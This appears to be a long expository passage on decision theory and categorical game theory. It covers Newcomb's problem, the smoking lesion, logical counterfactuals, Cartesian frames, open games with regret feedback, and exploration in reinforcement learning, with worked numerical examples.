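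Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025), in *Partial Markov Categories*, illustrate this with a well-known puzzle. A governor has pardoned one of the prisoners A, B and C at random, and the other two will die. Prisoner A asks the warden to name someone who will die. The warden doesn't lie and won't name A, and picks at random if both B and C will die. There are four possible cases:

| Warden names | Pardoned | Probability |
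|---|---|---|
| B | A | 1/6 |
| C | A | 1/6 |
| C | B | 1/3 |
| B | C | 1/3 |

The warden names B. Comparing the answer with "B" deletes the two middle rows and leaves 1/6 for A and 1/3 for C. These add up to 1/2, so normalizing them gives 1/3 for A, the same as before the warden spoke, and 2/3 for C.

Pearl's and Jeffrey's methods are the two standard ways of updating on uncertain evidence, and they can give different results. Di Lavore and Román prove that the two agree when the observation is a definite value. In the evidential rule, the supposed observation is always a definite action, so both methods give the same result.

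### Newcomb's problem with a comparator

Di Lavore and Román build a decision problem from three parts. An environment produces a hidden state and an observation. The agent turns the observation into an action. A partial process then takes the hidden state and the action, fails if they are incompatible, and otherwise returns a utility. To evaluate an action x, they compare the agent's output with x, normalize the resulting distribution over utilities, and take its average. The decision rule selects the x with the highest average.

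For Newcomb's problem, their program starts with an agent and a predictor that each choose between "one-box" and "two-box" with probability 1/2.

1. The four combinations of action and prediction have probability 1/4 each.
2. A comparator requires the prediction to equal the action, which deletes two combinations.
3. Comparing the action with "one-box" leaves a single combination, with probability 1/4 and utility 1000.
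4. Normalization raises its probability to 1, so one-boxing is worth 1000.

The same steps give 1 for two-boxing, so the program returns "one-box". The initial probabilities of 1/2 cancel out, so an agent that one-boxed only one time in a million would get the same two values.

No wire runs between the agent and the predictor in this model. The comparator treats its two inputs alike, so the diagram doesn't specify whether the prediction depends on the action, the action on the prediction, or both on something else. A causal theorist can't recover two-boxing by surgery on the diagram. If we replace the agent's box with "one-box", the comparator still keeps only the matching prediction, and the result is again 1000. The causal theorist has to object to the comparator itself and argue that a correlation with a past event should not survive an intervention.

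This predictor never errs. For a predictor with accuracy p, we can replace the comparator with a softer box that gives weight p to a match and 1 − p to a mismatch. After normalization,

V(one-box) = 1000p

V(two-box) = 1 · p + 1001 · (1 − p) = 1000(1 − p) + 1.

One-boxing is better when 2000p > 1001, that is, when p is above 0.5005.

| Accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 501 |
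| 0.6 | 600 | 401 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 101 |
| 1 | 1000 | 1 |

So the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one.

Di Lavore and Román also discuss Death in Damascus, where a merchant can stay in Damascus or pay a small price to flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where it predicts the merchant will be. If Death predicts perfectly, the merchant should stay under the evidential rule, because fleeing is evidence that Death is in Aleppo and only adds the cost of the trip. If the merchant can toss a coin that Death can't predict, the merchant should toss it under the same rule.

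### The smoking lesion

The standard objection to evidential decision theory is a case in which following the evidence looks foolish. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Di Lavore and Román use these utilities:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −999 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −1000 | 0 |

Smoking is better by 1 in each column and doesn't affect which column the agent is in, so a causal theorist smokes. But smoking is evidence of the gene. If, say, 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer, the evidential value of smoking is 1 − 300 = −299 and that of abstaining is −50. An agent following the evidential rule therefore abstains, giving up a pleasure to avoid bad news about a gene it already either has or doesn't have.

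The objection is awkward because the arithmetic is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Under the evidential rule, an agent should abstain if smoking raises the probability of cancer by more than 0.001, and should one-box if one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001. Anyone who wants to smoke and also to one-box has to find a difference between the cases that isn't in these numbers.

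Evidentialists usually look for it in what the agent knows about itself. As Soares and Fallenstein report, Ellery Eells argued that enough self-knowledge lets the theory avoid the problem in most such cases. The gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and an agent can notice whether it has this desire. Once it knows, its choice gives it no further evidence about the gene. Suppose that 40% of people with the desire get cancer, whether or not they smoke. An agent that feels the desire then compares −399 for smoking with −400 for abstaining, and smokes. In the string diagram, this takes one more comparator, on the wire that carries the desire. The same argument doesn't justify two-boxing if the predictor foresees the final decision and not just the inclination behind it. It also fails for the smoker if the gene affects the choice in some way that the agent can't notice.

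Soares and Fallenstein describe a case that they think this defense doesn't cover. An artificial agent that trades stocks assigns a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends the agent a message asking for $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this.

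An evidential agent that gets the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An agent that pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An agent that refuses loses money only if there is a scandal, so its expected loss is $0.6 million. The agent has no telltale desire to notice here, because the correlation comes from the researcher's prediction of the decision itself. The correlation arises the same way in Newcomb's problem, where the evidential agent gets rich.

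### When the agent knows what it will do

All of these calculations divide by the probability of the action. Now suppose the agent is a deterministic program that takes both boxes, and the distribution reflects this. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the joint distribution is:

| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
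| Agent two-boxes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The second row gives two-boxing a value of 0.1 × 1001 + 0.9 × 1 = 101. The first row gives no value, because every conditional probability in it is zero divided by zero.

A conditional only has to reproduce the joint distribution when we multiply it by the row's total. In the first row, this requirement says that 0 = 0 · c, and every c satisfies it. Here are three conditionals that are all correct:

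| Probability of each prediction, given one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1000 | One-box |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 900 | One-box |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | Two-box |

Di Lavore and colleagues treat two conditionals as equivalent if they differ only where the probability is zero. This is harmless in probability theory, but for this agent it means that the theory doesn't distinguish "if I one-boxed, I would get 1000" from "if I one-boxed, I would get nothing". The same gap arises in logic for the five-and-ten agent.

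We also can't simply require conditionals to be unique. Di Lavore and Román prove that in a partial Markov category with unique conditionals, any two processes with the same input and output types and the same probability of failure are equal, so a coin that always lands heads would equal one that always lands tails.

If processes may fail, the missing row could also be the zero state, which is what Lorenz and Tull's normalization returns. The zero state has no average utility to compare with 101. Di Lavore and Román's program would divide by zero at this point.

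With a perfect predictor, the problem can arise even for an agent that hasn't decided what to do. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, so it knows what the predictor did. If it sees 1000, the comparator rules out two-boxing, and if it sees an empty box, the comparator rules out one-boxing. Di Lavore and Román report that the evidential rule still selects one-boxing. In their general model, one supposes only the action and averages over what the agent might have seen, and one-boxing then coincides with a full box. An agent that also conditioned on what it saw would find that one of its two actions had probability zero.

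### Adding a little uncertainty

We can fill the empty first row by making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, for example by having it give one-boxing a probability of 1%. How to divide that 1% between the two predictions depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

| Source of the 1% | One-boxes, as predicted | One-boxes, against the prediction | Value of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
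| The agent is unsure what its program does, and the predictor tracks the program | 0.009 | 0.001 | 900 |
| The hardware may slip after the prediction | 0.001 | 0.009 | 100 |

Two-boxing is worth 101 in both cases. So the agent should one-box if it is unsure about its program and two-box if it is unsure about its hardware. Changing the 1% affects neither answer, because normalization cancels it.

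Soares and Fallenstein find this remedy unsatisfactory for a related reason. Like Demski and Garrabrant with their left-hand path, they consider an agent that would take the better action only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Conditional on taking that action, the agent expects to pay a large sum to have itself reset. In the five-and-ten problem, if a reset costs $8, the agent values taking the ten at only $2, so it takes the five. The conditional probabilities are now well defined, but they reflect the damage that would make this agent take the ten. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that undefined conditional probabilities are only part of the problem, because conditioning also brings in correlations unrelated to the action's merits.

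An evidentialist can say that a deliberating agent is already uncertain about its choice, so there is no need to add noise. This is reasonable for an agent that can't predict itself. But the agent still needs a view about what choosing differently would be evidence of, and the table shows how much depends on that view.

### Players who condition on what they see

Game theorists often use conditional probability without meeting this difficulty. *Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) extends open games to include chance events, randomized strategies and players with incomplete information. Players in these games condition on what they observe, but not on their own actions.

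The extension uses a hidden wire to carry the relevant random facts from the forward part of the game to the backward part. If the play and coplay functions were simply allowed to return probabilities, joining games in sequence would stop being associative, because the construction copies the output of the play function, which works only for deterministic processes. A context now consists of a set Θ of hidden states, a joint distribution p over hidden states and observations, and a continuation k that takes a hidden state and a move and returns a distribution over results.

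A Bayesian player who observes x first updates its beliefs about the hidden state:

p(θ | x) = p(θ, x) / (the sum over all θ′ of p(θ′, x)).

It then picks a move, possibly at random, that maximizes the expected value of k under these beliefs. The equilibrium condition covers only observations x that have positive probability, so this division is always defined.

In an example from Bolt and colleagues, two coins share the same bias. Each coin lands on its favored side 75% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. The player sees one coin land and guesses how the other landed, winning 1 for a correct guess. Two heads and two tails each have probability 5/16, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 3/16. A player who sees heads therefore believes that the other coin shows heads with probability 5/8, so the expected payoff is 5/8 for guessing heads and 3/8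 for guessing tails.

In equilibrium, this player never guesses tails after seeing heads, so that guess has probability zero. The value 3/8 is still well defined, because the player substitutes "tails" into k and keeps its beliefs about the hidden coin unchanged. If we model Newcomb's problem this way, with the prediction as the hidden state, the player's beliefs about the prediction are the same for both moves, so two-boxing is better by 1. The player uses evidence as an evidentialist would, but evaluates its own move by substitution, as in any open game.

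### Observations of probability zero

Two 2025 papers develop partial Markov categories further, and both deal with events of probability zero. *Partial Markov Categories* extends Di Lavore and Román's earlier paper but leaves out its treatment of decision theory. It mentions Newcomb's problem only as one of several apparent paradoxes whose solution depends on how one reads the unstated assumptions.

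Di Lavore and colleagues mainly add a separate operation for observing an exact value of a continuous quantity. The probability that a temperature is exactly 20 degrees is zero, so comparing the temperature with 20 leaves nothing to normalize. Under the new operation's rule, after observing x on a wire, one may replace the wire with a fresh copy of x. Di Lavore and colleagues prove that one can compute the result of such observations from conditionals in the original Markov category. If the temperature has a probability density, the usual formula gives a sensible conditional at 20 degrees, so conditioning on an event of probability zero can sometimes give a meaningful answer. But an unchosen action has no density around it, and its conditional in the original category is the arbitrary one from the empty row.

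*Order in Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and colleagues, 2025) gives a principled way to choose among conditionals. For finite tables, one process is below another if each of its entries is at most as large as the corresponding entry of the other. Among the conditionals that, for each input, either give a full distribution or fail completely, there is a smallest one. Its entries are zero wherever the data do not determine them, and the paper describes it as containing no "junk information". The comparator is the smallest conditional of the copying operation. For continuous quantities, a smallest conditional may not exist.

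They also prove that, under conditions that finite tables satisfy, updating on evidence never makes that evidence less probable. Supposing that one has one-boxed should raise the probability of one-boxing to 1, but if that probability starts at zero, rescaling leaves it at zero.

For the agent that always two-boxes, the smallest conditional fills the first row with zeros. These zeros mean that the distribution contains no information about one-boxing, not that one-boxing has a payoff of zero. Treating them as payoffs would favor two-boxing with the numbers used so far, since 101 is more than 0. Subtracting 1001 from every payoff doesn't change the decision problem, but it makes two-boxing worth −900, so the same mistake would then favor one-boxing.

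## Varying the program, the policy or the frame instead of the action

If an agent is certain which action it will take, neither logic nor probability theory determines what would happen if it took the other one. Some people conclude that the action is the wrong thing to vary.

Suppose a program's code maximizes money, and the program turns left because left brings more. If it had turned right, some part of this description would have been false. The researcher Jessica Taylor lists three possibilities: turning right might have maximized money, the program might have maximized something else, or it might not have been a maximizer at all. The last two involve different programs, which are easy to imagine. A logical counterfactual keeps the code and changes only the output, so it requires the first possibility, which Taylor thinks is the weirdest of the three.

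Taylor also objects that reasoning from such a supposition soon leads to a contradiction. Suppositions about another program don't have this limit, and they are all an outsider needs to rank programs by their results.

A critic of the impossible supposition still has to explain why it feels natural. Taylor imagines a robot that learns its source code is A, feels free to do X or Y, and does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X. It would still like to say it could have done Y, but in a world where it did Y, A would have returned Y. Taylor offers two ways to respect the robot's earlier feeling that it was free without supposing such a world.

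### No fact about the other action

The first is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. While deciding, though, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can use material conditionals, the "if" statements of ordinary logic. It works out what each action would guarantee and takes the one with the best guarantee. Taylor described this method earlier in *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, where an agent considers what its decision logically implies according to its own beliefs.

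Once the robot knows that it did X, every material conditional that begins "if the robot did Y" is true, because the robot didn't do Y. The robot therefore has alternatives to compare only while it doesn't know what it did. This makes it hard to judge anyone else's choice, which Taylor considers the view's main problem. An observer with a faster computer may already know that A returns X, and then has nothing informative to compare X with. Here the better-informed observer is the one who can't make the comparison, which counts against one commenter's reply that the agent who knows more is simply more right.

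The five-and-ten problem also comes back, because an agent that becomes sure of its action too early can prove terrible things about the other one. Taylor accepts that nonrealists probably need the chicken rule and that Troll Bridge is then a problem for them. Demski would replace material conditionals with conditional probabilities that are taken as basic rather than defined as ratios of other probabilities. An agent can then have probabilities conditional on an action to which it assigns probability zero, and Demski claims that it can avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. However, the agent still needs a source for these conditional probabilities.

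Taylor later made nonrealism more precise using linear logic, in which using a premise uses it up. For example, a dollar can become a candy bar or a gumball, but not both. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has a single token called Start, one rule that turns Start into five dollars, and another that turns it into ten. It can write a proof with either rule but can carry out only one. Other rules let it conclude from "I took the five" that its program returns "five", and likewise for the ten. It can't use these rules until it has acted, so it can't use them to deduce its choice in advance. Taylor notes that this fails if the program must answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run the program to the end before acting. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a response to Taylor's model, raises a different concern, that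 the bug in the five-and-ten problem is so specific that inventing a formalism without it isn't especially hard.

A last problem with comparing actions arises when an agent learns something before it chooses. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks you for money. On tails, it pays you a larger sum if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays. An agent that updates on seeing heads and then compares actions refuses, which goes against the plan it would have made before the toss. Taylor's second proposal avoids this by varying the whole plan.

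### A different action from different code

A policy is a function from everything an agent might observe to an action. Source code implements a policy, and the same code can't implement two. Taylor applies this to the robot:

1. The robot saw that its code was A, and did X.
2. If it had done Y on seeing A, its policy would have been different.
3. A different policy requires different code, say B.
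4. A robot with code B would have seen B when it inspected itself.

In its question, the robot mistakenly held fixed what it had seen and varied what it did next, although what it saw depended on its whole policy. People miss this because they assume observations depend only on earlier actions. Without that assumption, we can describe a consistent world in which the robot does Y, but in that world it has different code and sees that code when it looks.

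This policy-dependent source code also blocks the spurious proof. The proof relies on the fact that code A returns "five". An agent that expects to have different code if it takes the ten can't use this fact to work out what would happen if it took the ten. Taylor therefore sees no need for the chicken rule.

Taylor admits that the theory leaves open which program B is. One commenter suggests a program A′ that matches A except that it returns Y in this situation. This is much like surgery on a causal diagram, and it resembles Lewis's small miracle. Taylor accepts this as one version, but warns that a special case inserted into the code may be the kind of dumb reason that the troll at Troll Bridge punishes. Taylor also expects a robot that finds code B to learn that its programmers wrote B, and that something earlier led them to write it, all the way back to different initial conditions, laws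 or chance events. This changed history resembles Dorr's different past.

Demski objects that the rewritten history makes the agent rely on payoffs from worlds that have little to do with the decision at hand. For example, an agent may have faced the five-and-ten problem many times and learned that left brings 10 and right brings 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine worlds in which its code goes right despite this experience, and these worlds may be very unlike ours. If, to use invented numbers, going right brings 100 in a tenth of them and 5 in the rest, it is worth 14.5 on average, so the agent goes right and gets 5. Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine a pure maximizer going right. That may be so, but it doesn't address whether the payoffs in these worlds are relevant.

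Taylor started as a nonrealist and then came to prefer policy-dependent source code. After the work on linear logic, Taylor leaned back towards nonrealism, partly because policy-dependent source code needs a collection of deterministic universes instead of one.

### Asking from outside

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* distinguishes external problems from reflective ones. In an external problem, an outside observer asks which decision brings the most utility. The observer wants to maximize utility, but the agents being compared need not. In a reflective problem, an agent that knows its own source code asks what it should do. If it knows that it is a utility maximizer, it is asking which decision is best for a utility maximizer, and only one decision is consistent with that question unless two options tie.

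Leong wants every alternative to be a consistent model of the world. He calls such a model a raw counterfactual. Surgery on an action doesn't produce one, because it describes someone who is a defector until the moment of choice and then magically cooperates. Leong regards surgery as a useful shortcut that fails when the agent's past affects the result, as in Newcomb's problem.

If the facts leave only one consistent option, Leong erases some of them. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0, so it should take the ten. Because the agent has forgotten its code, no proof about that code can interfere with this reasoning.

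Erasing too much or too little causes problems. Suppose that after one-boxing you will choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after two-boxing between nothing and $10 million. If you forget that you maximize utility, you can't tell what your later self will choose, so "one-box" has no definite payoff. Leong instead compares policies that cover all three choices. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a full box already implies that you one-box, so you have to forget that you have seen that it is full. Leong later wrote, in *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, that this step had always felt shaky and wasn't the best way to frame the situation.

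Demski doubts that erasure explains much, because there are so many ways to choose what to forget. Leong answers that a rule for forgetting would at least yield consistent alternatives. Demski also thinks impossible situations matter to a good choice. Suppose a perfect predictor serves you only meals it predicts you will eat. When a plate of something you hate arrives, you can infer that you will eat it. You should still be the sort of agent that would refuse, because then the plate never arrives. Leong can remove the contradiction by describing this as a program's response to an input that represents the plate. Demski finds "input" too narrow, since an agent may also learn what it will do from its own reasoning.

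### Cartesian frames

Both Taylor and Leong decide which alternatives to allow by telling a story about the agent. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from the alternatives themselves. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair. One can write it as a matrix with A as rows, E as columns and a world in each cell. A frame therefore includes the function that Demski and Garrabrant say an embedded agent lacks. But each frame is only one way to divide the world into agent and environment. For example, a football player's teammates are part of the environment in the player's frame but part of the agent in the team's frame.

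Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the rows as ways the agent can choose to be, not as outputs. For example, an agent that can see the weather has a row for "carry an umbrella only if it rains". The theory assumes the agent is free to choose a row and doesn't predict or recommend a choice.

Newcomb's problem, with utilities standing in for worlds, gives this frame:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
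|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1000 | 0 |
| Two-box | 1001 | 1 |

A perfect predictor rules out the cells with payoffs 0 and 1001. *Fake Options in Newcomb's Problem* describes a one-boxer who writes "not possible" in both and thinks it is a mistake to consider them. The first reply objects that decision theory can't do without considering impossible things. A frame can't have cells marked "not possible", because its function needs a value for every pair of row and column. Garrabrant and colleagues define operations that shrink a frame, where "committing" deletes rows and "assuming" deletes columns. But the two impossible cells are in different rows and different columns, so removing both this way leaves at most one cell, and the agent no longer has a choice.

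We can instead draw a new frame whose rows are programs and whose only column is a predictor that runs whichever program it finds:

| | Predictor runs the program |
|---|---|
| Program that one-boxes | 1000 |
| Program that two-boxes | 1 |

The content of the box now depends on the row instead of the column, so the table no longer has impossible cells, and one-boxing is better.

To compare frames, the theory uses morphisms. A morphism lets the agent of one frame stand in for the agent of another. It translates each option of the first agent into an option of the second, and each option of the second environment back into an option of the first. Whichever frame we use to look up the result, we must get the same world. In symbols, a morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions g : A → B and h : F → E such that

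a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

Suppose a driver can take the seaside road or the highway, and then discovers a country road. There is a morphism from the old frame to the new one, because each old road is still available and gives the same result in the same weather.

No morphism connects the two Newcomb frames in either direction. To go from the first to the second, we would have to match the second frame's single column with "full" or "empty" in the first. But the "full" column contains 1001 and the "empty" column contains 0, neither of which appears in the second frame. To go the other way, we would need a row of the first frame with the same result in both columns, and there is none. So the frames don't describe the same choice at two levels of detail. The theory can express both, but whether to one-box depends on which frame we use.

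They also differ in what the agent can see. In Garrabrant's theory, an agent observes whether the box is full if it can combine any two of its options into "do the first if it is full and the second if it is empty". It controls whether the box is full if one option guarantees a full box and another guarantees an empty one. An agent can't both observe and control this, because it could then make the box empty exactly when the box is full. In the second frame, the agent controls the content of the box and therefore can't observe it. This is one possible explanation for why Leong had to erase the observation that the box is full.

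### Which program is "I"?

Each of these proposals restores a set of things that can vary freely, like the strategy set Σ of an open game. The rules of a game justify this set. Demski thinks a robot's options are just as unproblematic, because its code goes through a given list of outputs even if the robot can predict which one it will select. Leong points out that some programs never go through such a list, and that an outsider may want to criticize an agent for ignoring a good option.

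*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025), which Herrmann co-wrote, recommends a stricter test. An agent's model should include propositions about its own actions, but it shouldn't force the agent to rank anything the agent considers impossible. The post criticizes Leonard Savage's theory for requiring preferences about absurd acts, such as controlling a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. It prefers the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, where every proposition the agent considers has positive probability. But if an agent is certain that it will take the five, this test also removes "I take the ten". Herrmann thinks the framework needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see itself as having control, which Cartesian frames assume from the start.

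Taylor's proposal about source code removes one contradiction, because "code A returns Y" is logically false, while "the programmers installed B, and B returns Y" is false but logically possible. But the robot wants to know what would happen if *it* did Y. That question makes sense if "it" means the machine, which could have run B. If "it" means program A, then "I am running as B" is as impossible as the supposition Taylor wanted to avoid. Leong's erasure raises the same question about what "it" refers to, because an agent that forgets its code has to count several programs as possible versions of itself.

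Varying the program is natural when a person is deciding which program to install. In program equilibrium, for instance, the players choose programs instead of moves, so each program is a strategy selected from outside. But program A is already running when it evaluates its options, and it can replace itself with B only by first returning one of A's own outputs.

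## Where the payoff of an unchosen action comes from

An agent that compares actions, policies or whole programs needs a payoff for each alternative it doesn't take. In an open game, the modeller supplies these payoffs in the continuation k. An agent could also learn them by trying the alternatives, or work them out from its beliefs about how others would react. These methods can give different payoffs for the same unchosen action.

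### Sending the payoff function back to the players

In the open games described so far, each backward wire usually carries a single payoff. If both prisoners cooperate, Row's wire carries a 3, and Row can't tell from this number whether defecting would have brought more. The modeller makes that comparison by applying the equilibrium condition to the finished diagram.

Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, calls this a serious conceptual flaw. In the study of narrative, dialogue that the characters can hear is "diegetic" and a voice-over is "extra-diegetic". An open game's moves and payoffs are diegetic in this sense, but the players' reasoning about other moves is extra-diegetic because it happens outside the game. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) had described processes that interact with both an environment and a "controller". By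 that standard, Capucci argues, a recent version of open games had no agents, because it attached the players' preferences to a wire as a label and no process used them.

The remedy is to send whole payoff functions backwards. If one wire carries moves from a set Y forwards, its partner now carries a function from Y to payoffs backwards. A stage of the game that turns x into f(x) and receives the function u from the next stage passes back the function that sends x to u(f(x)). In the entry game, the entrant receives the same function k′ as before, which gives 0 for staying out and −1 for entering against an incumbent that fights. The modeller no longer has to write a coplay function, because the play function determines it.

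When there are two players, the joint payoff function has to be split between them. Let x and y be their strategies, and let u give both players' payoffs for every pair of strategies. Capucci's map, the "Nashator", is

n(x, y, u) = (u(–, y), u(x, –)).

The first player receives u(–, y), in which the other player's strategy stays at y and only the first player's own strategy varies. The second player receives u(x, –). For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, with Row's payoff first, the two functions are:

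| Own move | Row receives u(–, cooperate) | Column receives u(cooperate, –) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

Each player can now see that defecting would raise its own payoff from 3 to 5. (Each player also sees the other's payoffs, which Capucci regards as a defect of this simple version.)

One can also send back the change in payoff instead of the payoff itself. Capucci identifies this with what game theorists call regret. If the players have chosen the pair z, the regret function sends every other pair z′ to u(z′) − u(z). For mutual cooperation, it gives:

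| Alternative | Change for Row | Change for Column |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Only Row defects | +2 | −3 |
| Only Column defects | −3 | +2 |
| Both defect | −2 | −2 |

When the Nashator splits this function, Row receives the first two lines and Column receives the first and third. Each sees a gain of 2 from defecting. Neither receives the last line, which shows that both lose 2 if both defect.

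### Joint deviations and fixed points

From mutual defection, a player who switches alone loses 1, but if both switch, each gains 2. Whether the players can consider switching together depends on how the modeller builds the game. If the modeller converts both players' moves into a game together, the feedback is a function on pairs of strategies, so the players form a coalition that can compare all four pairs. If the modeller converts each player's moves separately and then joins the results, each player's feedback is a function of its own strategy only.

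The Nashator turns a payoff function over joint actions into a separate function for each player, so it breaks up coalitions. Capucci notes that there is no standard way to form a coalition, because its members would have to agree on how to divide the payoffs. The split also loses information. Around mutual defection, the two players' functions together cover only three of the four cells, leaving out mutual cooperation.

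The modeller completes the game by adding a separate box for each player's selection function, which turns the payoff function the player receives into a set of acceptable strategies. The whole diagram is then a function G that takes a list of strategies s and returns every list that is a best response to s. Capucci proves that s is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a fixed point of G, meaning that s belongs to G(s).

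A small coordination game shows what the theorem leaves open. Two players each choose a or b. Both get 2 if they both choose a, both get 1 if they both choose b, and otherwise they get nothing. Then

- G(a, a) contains only (a, a)
- G(b, b) contains only (b, b)
- G(a, b) contains only (b, a)
- G(b, a) contains only (a, b).

The first two lines are the two equilibria. But players who start at (a, b) and always switch simultaneously to their best responses will swap choices forever. The theorem identifies where such a process can stop, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

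### Is the player now embedded?

Capucci's construction puts the players' comparison inside the model, but the payoffs they compare still come from the modeller. The function u has a value for every combination of strategies, and in the simplest version the box at the end of the diagram returns u whatever the players did.

In the five-and-ten problem, such a player would see that taking the five has a regret of 5, and would take the ten. But someone has already separated the player from her environment and supplied the resulting payoff function, u, on a wire. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy has no such wire, and the diagram doesn't show how she could construct u herself.

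Capucci compares the players in these games to a neural network in training. Training sends back the slope of the network's error, which indicates how the error would change if the output were slightly different. The network therefore gets information even about outputs it didn't produce, and this information comes from an error function that a programmer chose.

### How software tests a deviation

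The Open Game Engine is a program for building open games and checking their equilibria. *Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of software to study irrigation. Three farmers along a channel share 10 units of water. Each can open the gate a crack and take 2 units, or flood the field and take up to 5. The user proposes a strategy for each farmer, and the program lists every farmer who could do better, with their current payoff, their best move and the payoff from that move. An empty list means the strategies are a Nash equilibrium.

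| Farmers' moves | Result |
|---|---|
| All three open a crack | Each gets 2 and would get 5 by flooding |
| All three flood | Empty list |
| The first two flood and the third opens a crack | Empty list |

The last result may look odd, but the first two farmers have taken all the water, so the third gets nothing either way.

Frey and colleagues then add a monitor, who can work or shirk. If the monitor shirks and all three farmers flood, the program reports that the monitor gets 0 and would get 2 by working. It computes the 2 with the farmers still flooding. Yet when the monitor works and the first two farmers open a crack, the third gets 0.5 by flooding and would get 1.6 by opening a crack. A real farmer might well change behaviour when the monitor works, but the test for the monitor doesn't include this response.

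In another version, there are four farmers and the last one is also the monitor. Suppose this farmer works as monitor but floods the field, while the others open a crack. The program lists the farmer twice, once with a recommendation to shirk while still flooding, and once with a recommendation to open a crack while still working as monitor. It thus treats the farmer's two decisions as if two people made them. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* addresses this by letting a player's selection function cover several decisions at once.

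A modeller can also test one part of a long process. CyberCat Institute's *A software engine for game theoretic modelling part 2* (2022) analyses a simplified protocol for adding blocks to a blockchain. In each round, one participant may propose a block and two others vote on which block comes last in the chain. Their rewards depend on what happens in the next round. To test a single round, the modeller supplies the existing chain and a function that computes the next round's rewards from this round's moves, and honest behaviour passes this test.

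The honest strategies also contain a rule for a chain with no unique last block. Honest participants never reach this situation, but the rule matters in a second analysis, where the round starts from a chain that an earlier proposer deliberately delayed. In both analyses, the payoff of a dishonest vote comes from running the modeller's function on a move that nobody made.

### From checking equilibria to learning

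CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* describes how the engine's developers adapted it for a pilot project with an airline that wanted ticket prices to take competitors into account. In theory, an open game's equilibrium test returns "yes" or "no". The developers replaced this answer with a number, the payoff of the current strategy, and added an optimiser that repeatedly adjusts the strategy to raise that payoff.

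The adapted engine can hold one airline's pricing policy fixed and compute the other's best response, with strong guarantees that the process will converge. It can also let both airlines learn at once, which has few guarantees, although CyberCat Institute reports that it usually works well in practice.

The source of the payoffs depends on the learning method. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, describe several methods in one framework. At one extreme is dynamic programming, which assumes a perfect model of the environment. It computes the value of every action from the model and doesn't need to try any of them, so the payoff of an unchosen action still comes from a given function. At the other extreme, an agent without a model acts, observes what it gets, and keeps a table Q of estimated values. After trying an action a and receiving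 a total return G, it updates

Q(a) ← (1 − α) · Q(a) + α · G,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the agent learns. (In problems with several states, there is a separate entry for each action in each state.)

Suppose such an agent faces the five-and-ten problem many times with α = ½, both entries start at 0, and it happens to take the five first. Q(5) then rises to 2.5. If the agent always takes the action with the higher entry, it takes the five forever. Q(5) approaches 5 while Q(10) stays at 0, which is a spurious counterfactual that arises without any proof.

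The usual solution is ε-greedy exploration. With a small probability ε, the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest entry. When this agent first tries the ten, Q(10) rises from 0 to 5. Q(5) is still slightly below 5, so the agent prefers the ten from then on. With exploration, the payoff assigned to an unchosen action comes from earlier occasions when the agent took it.

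### What random exploration can get wrong

Demski and Garrabrant agree that exploration can eventually teach an agent realistic counterfactuals if it plays similar games often enough, but they add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it may treat exploration as a special case and not apply what it learns to its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is a rule like the chicken rule, which makes an agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of what it will do.

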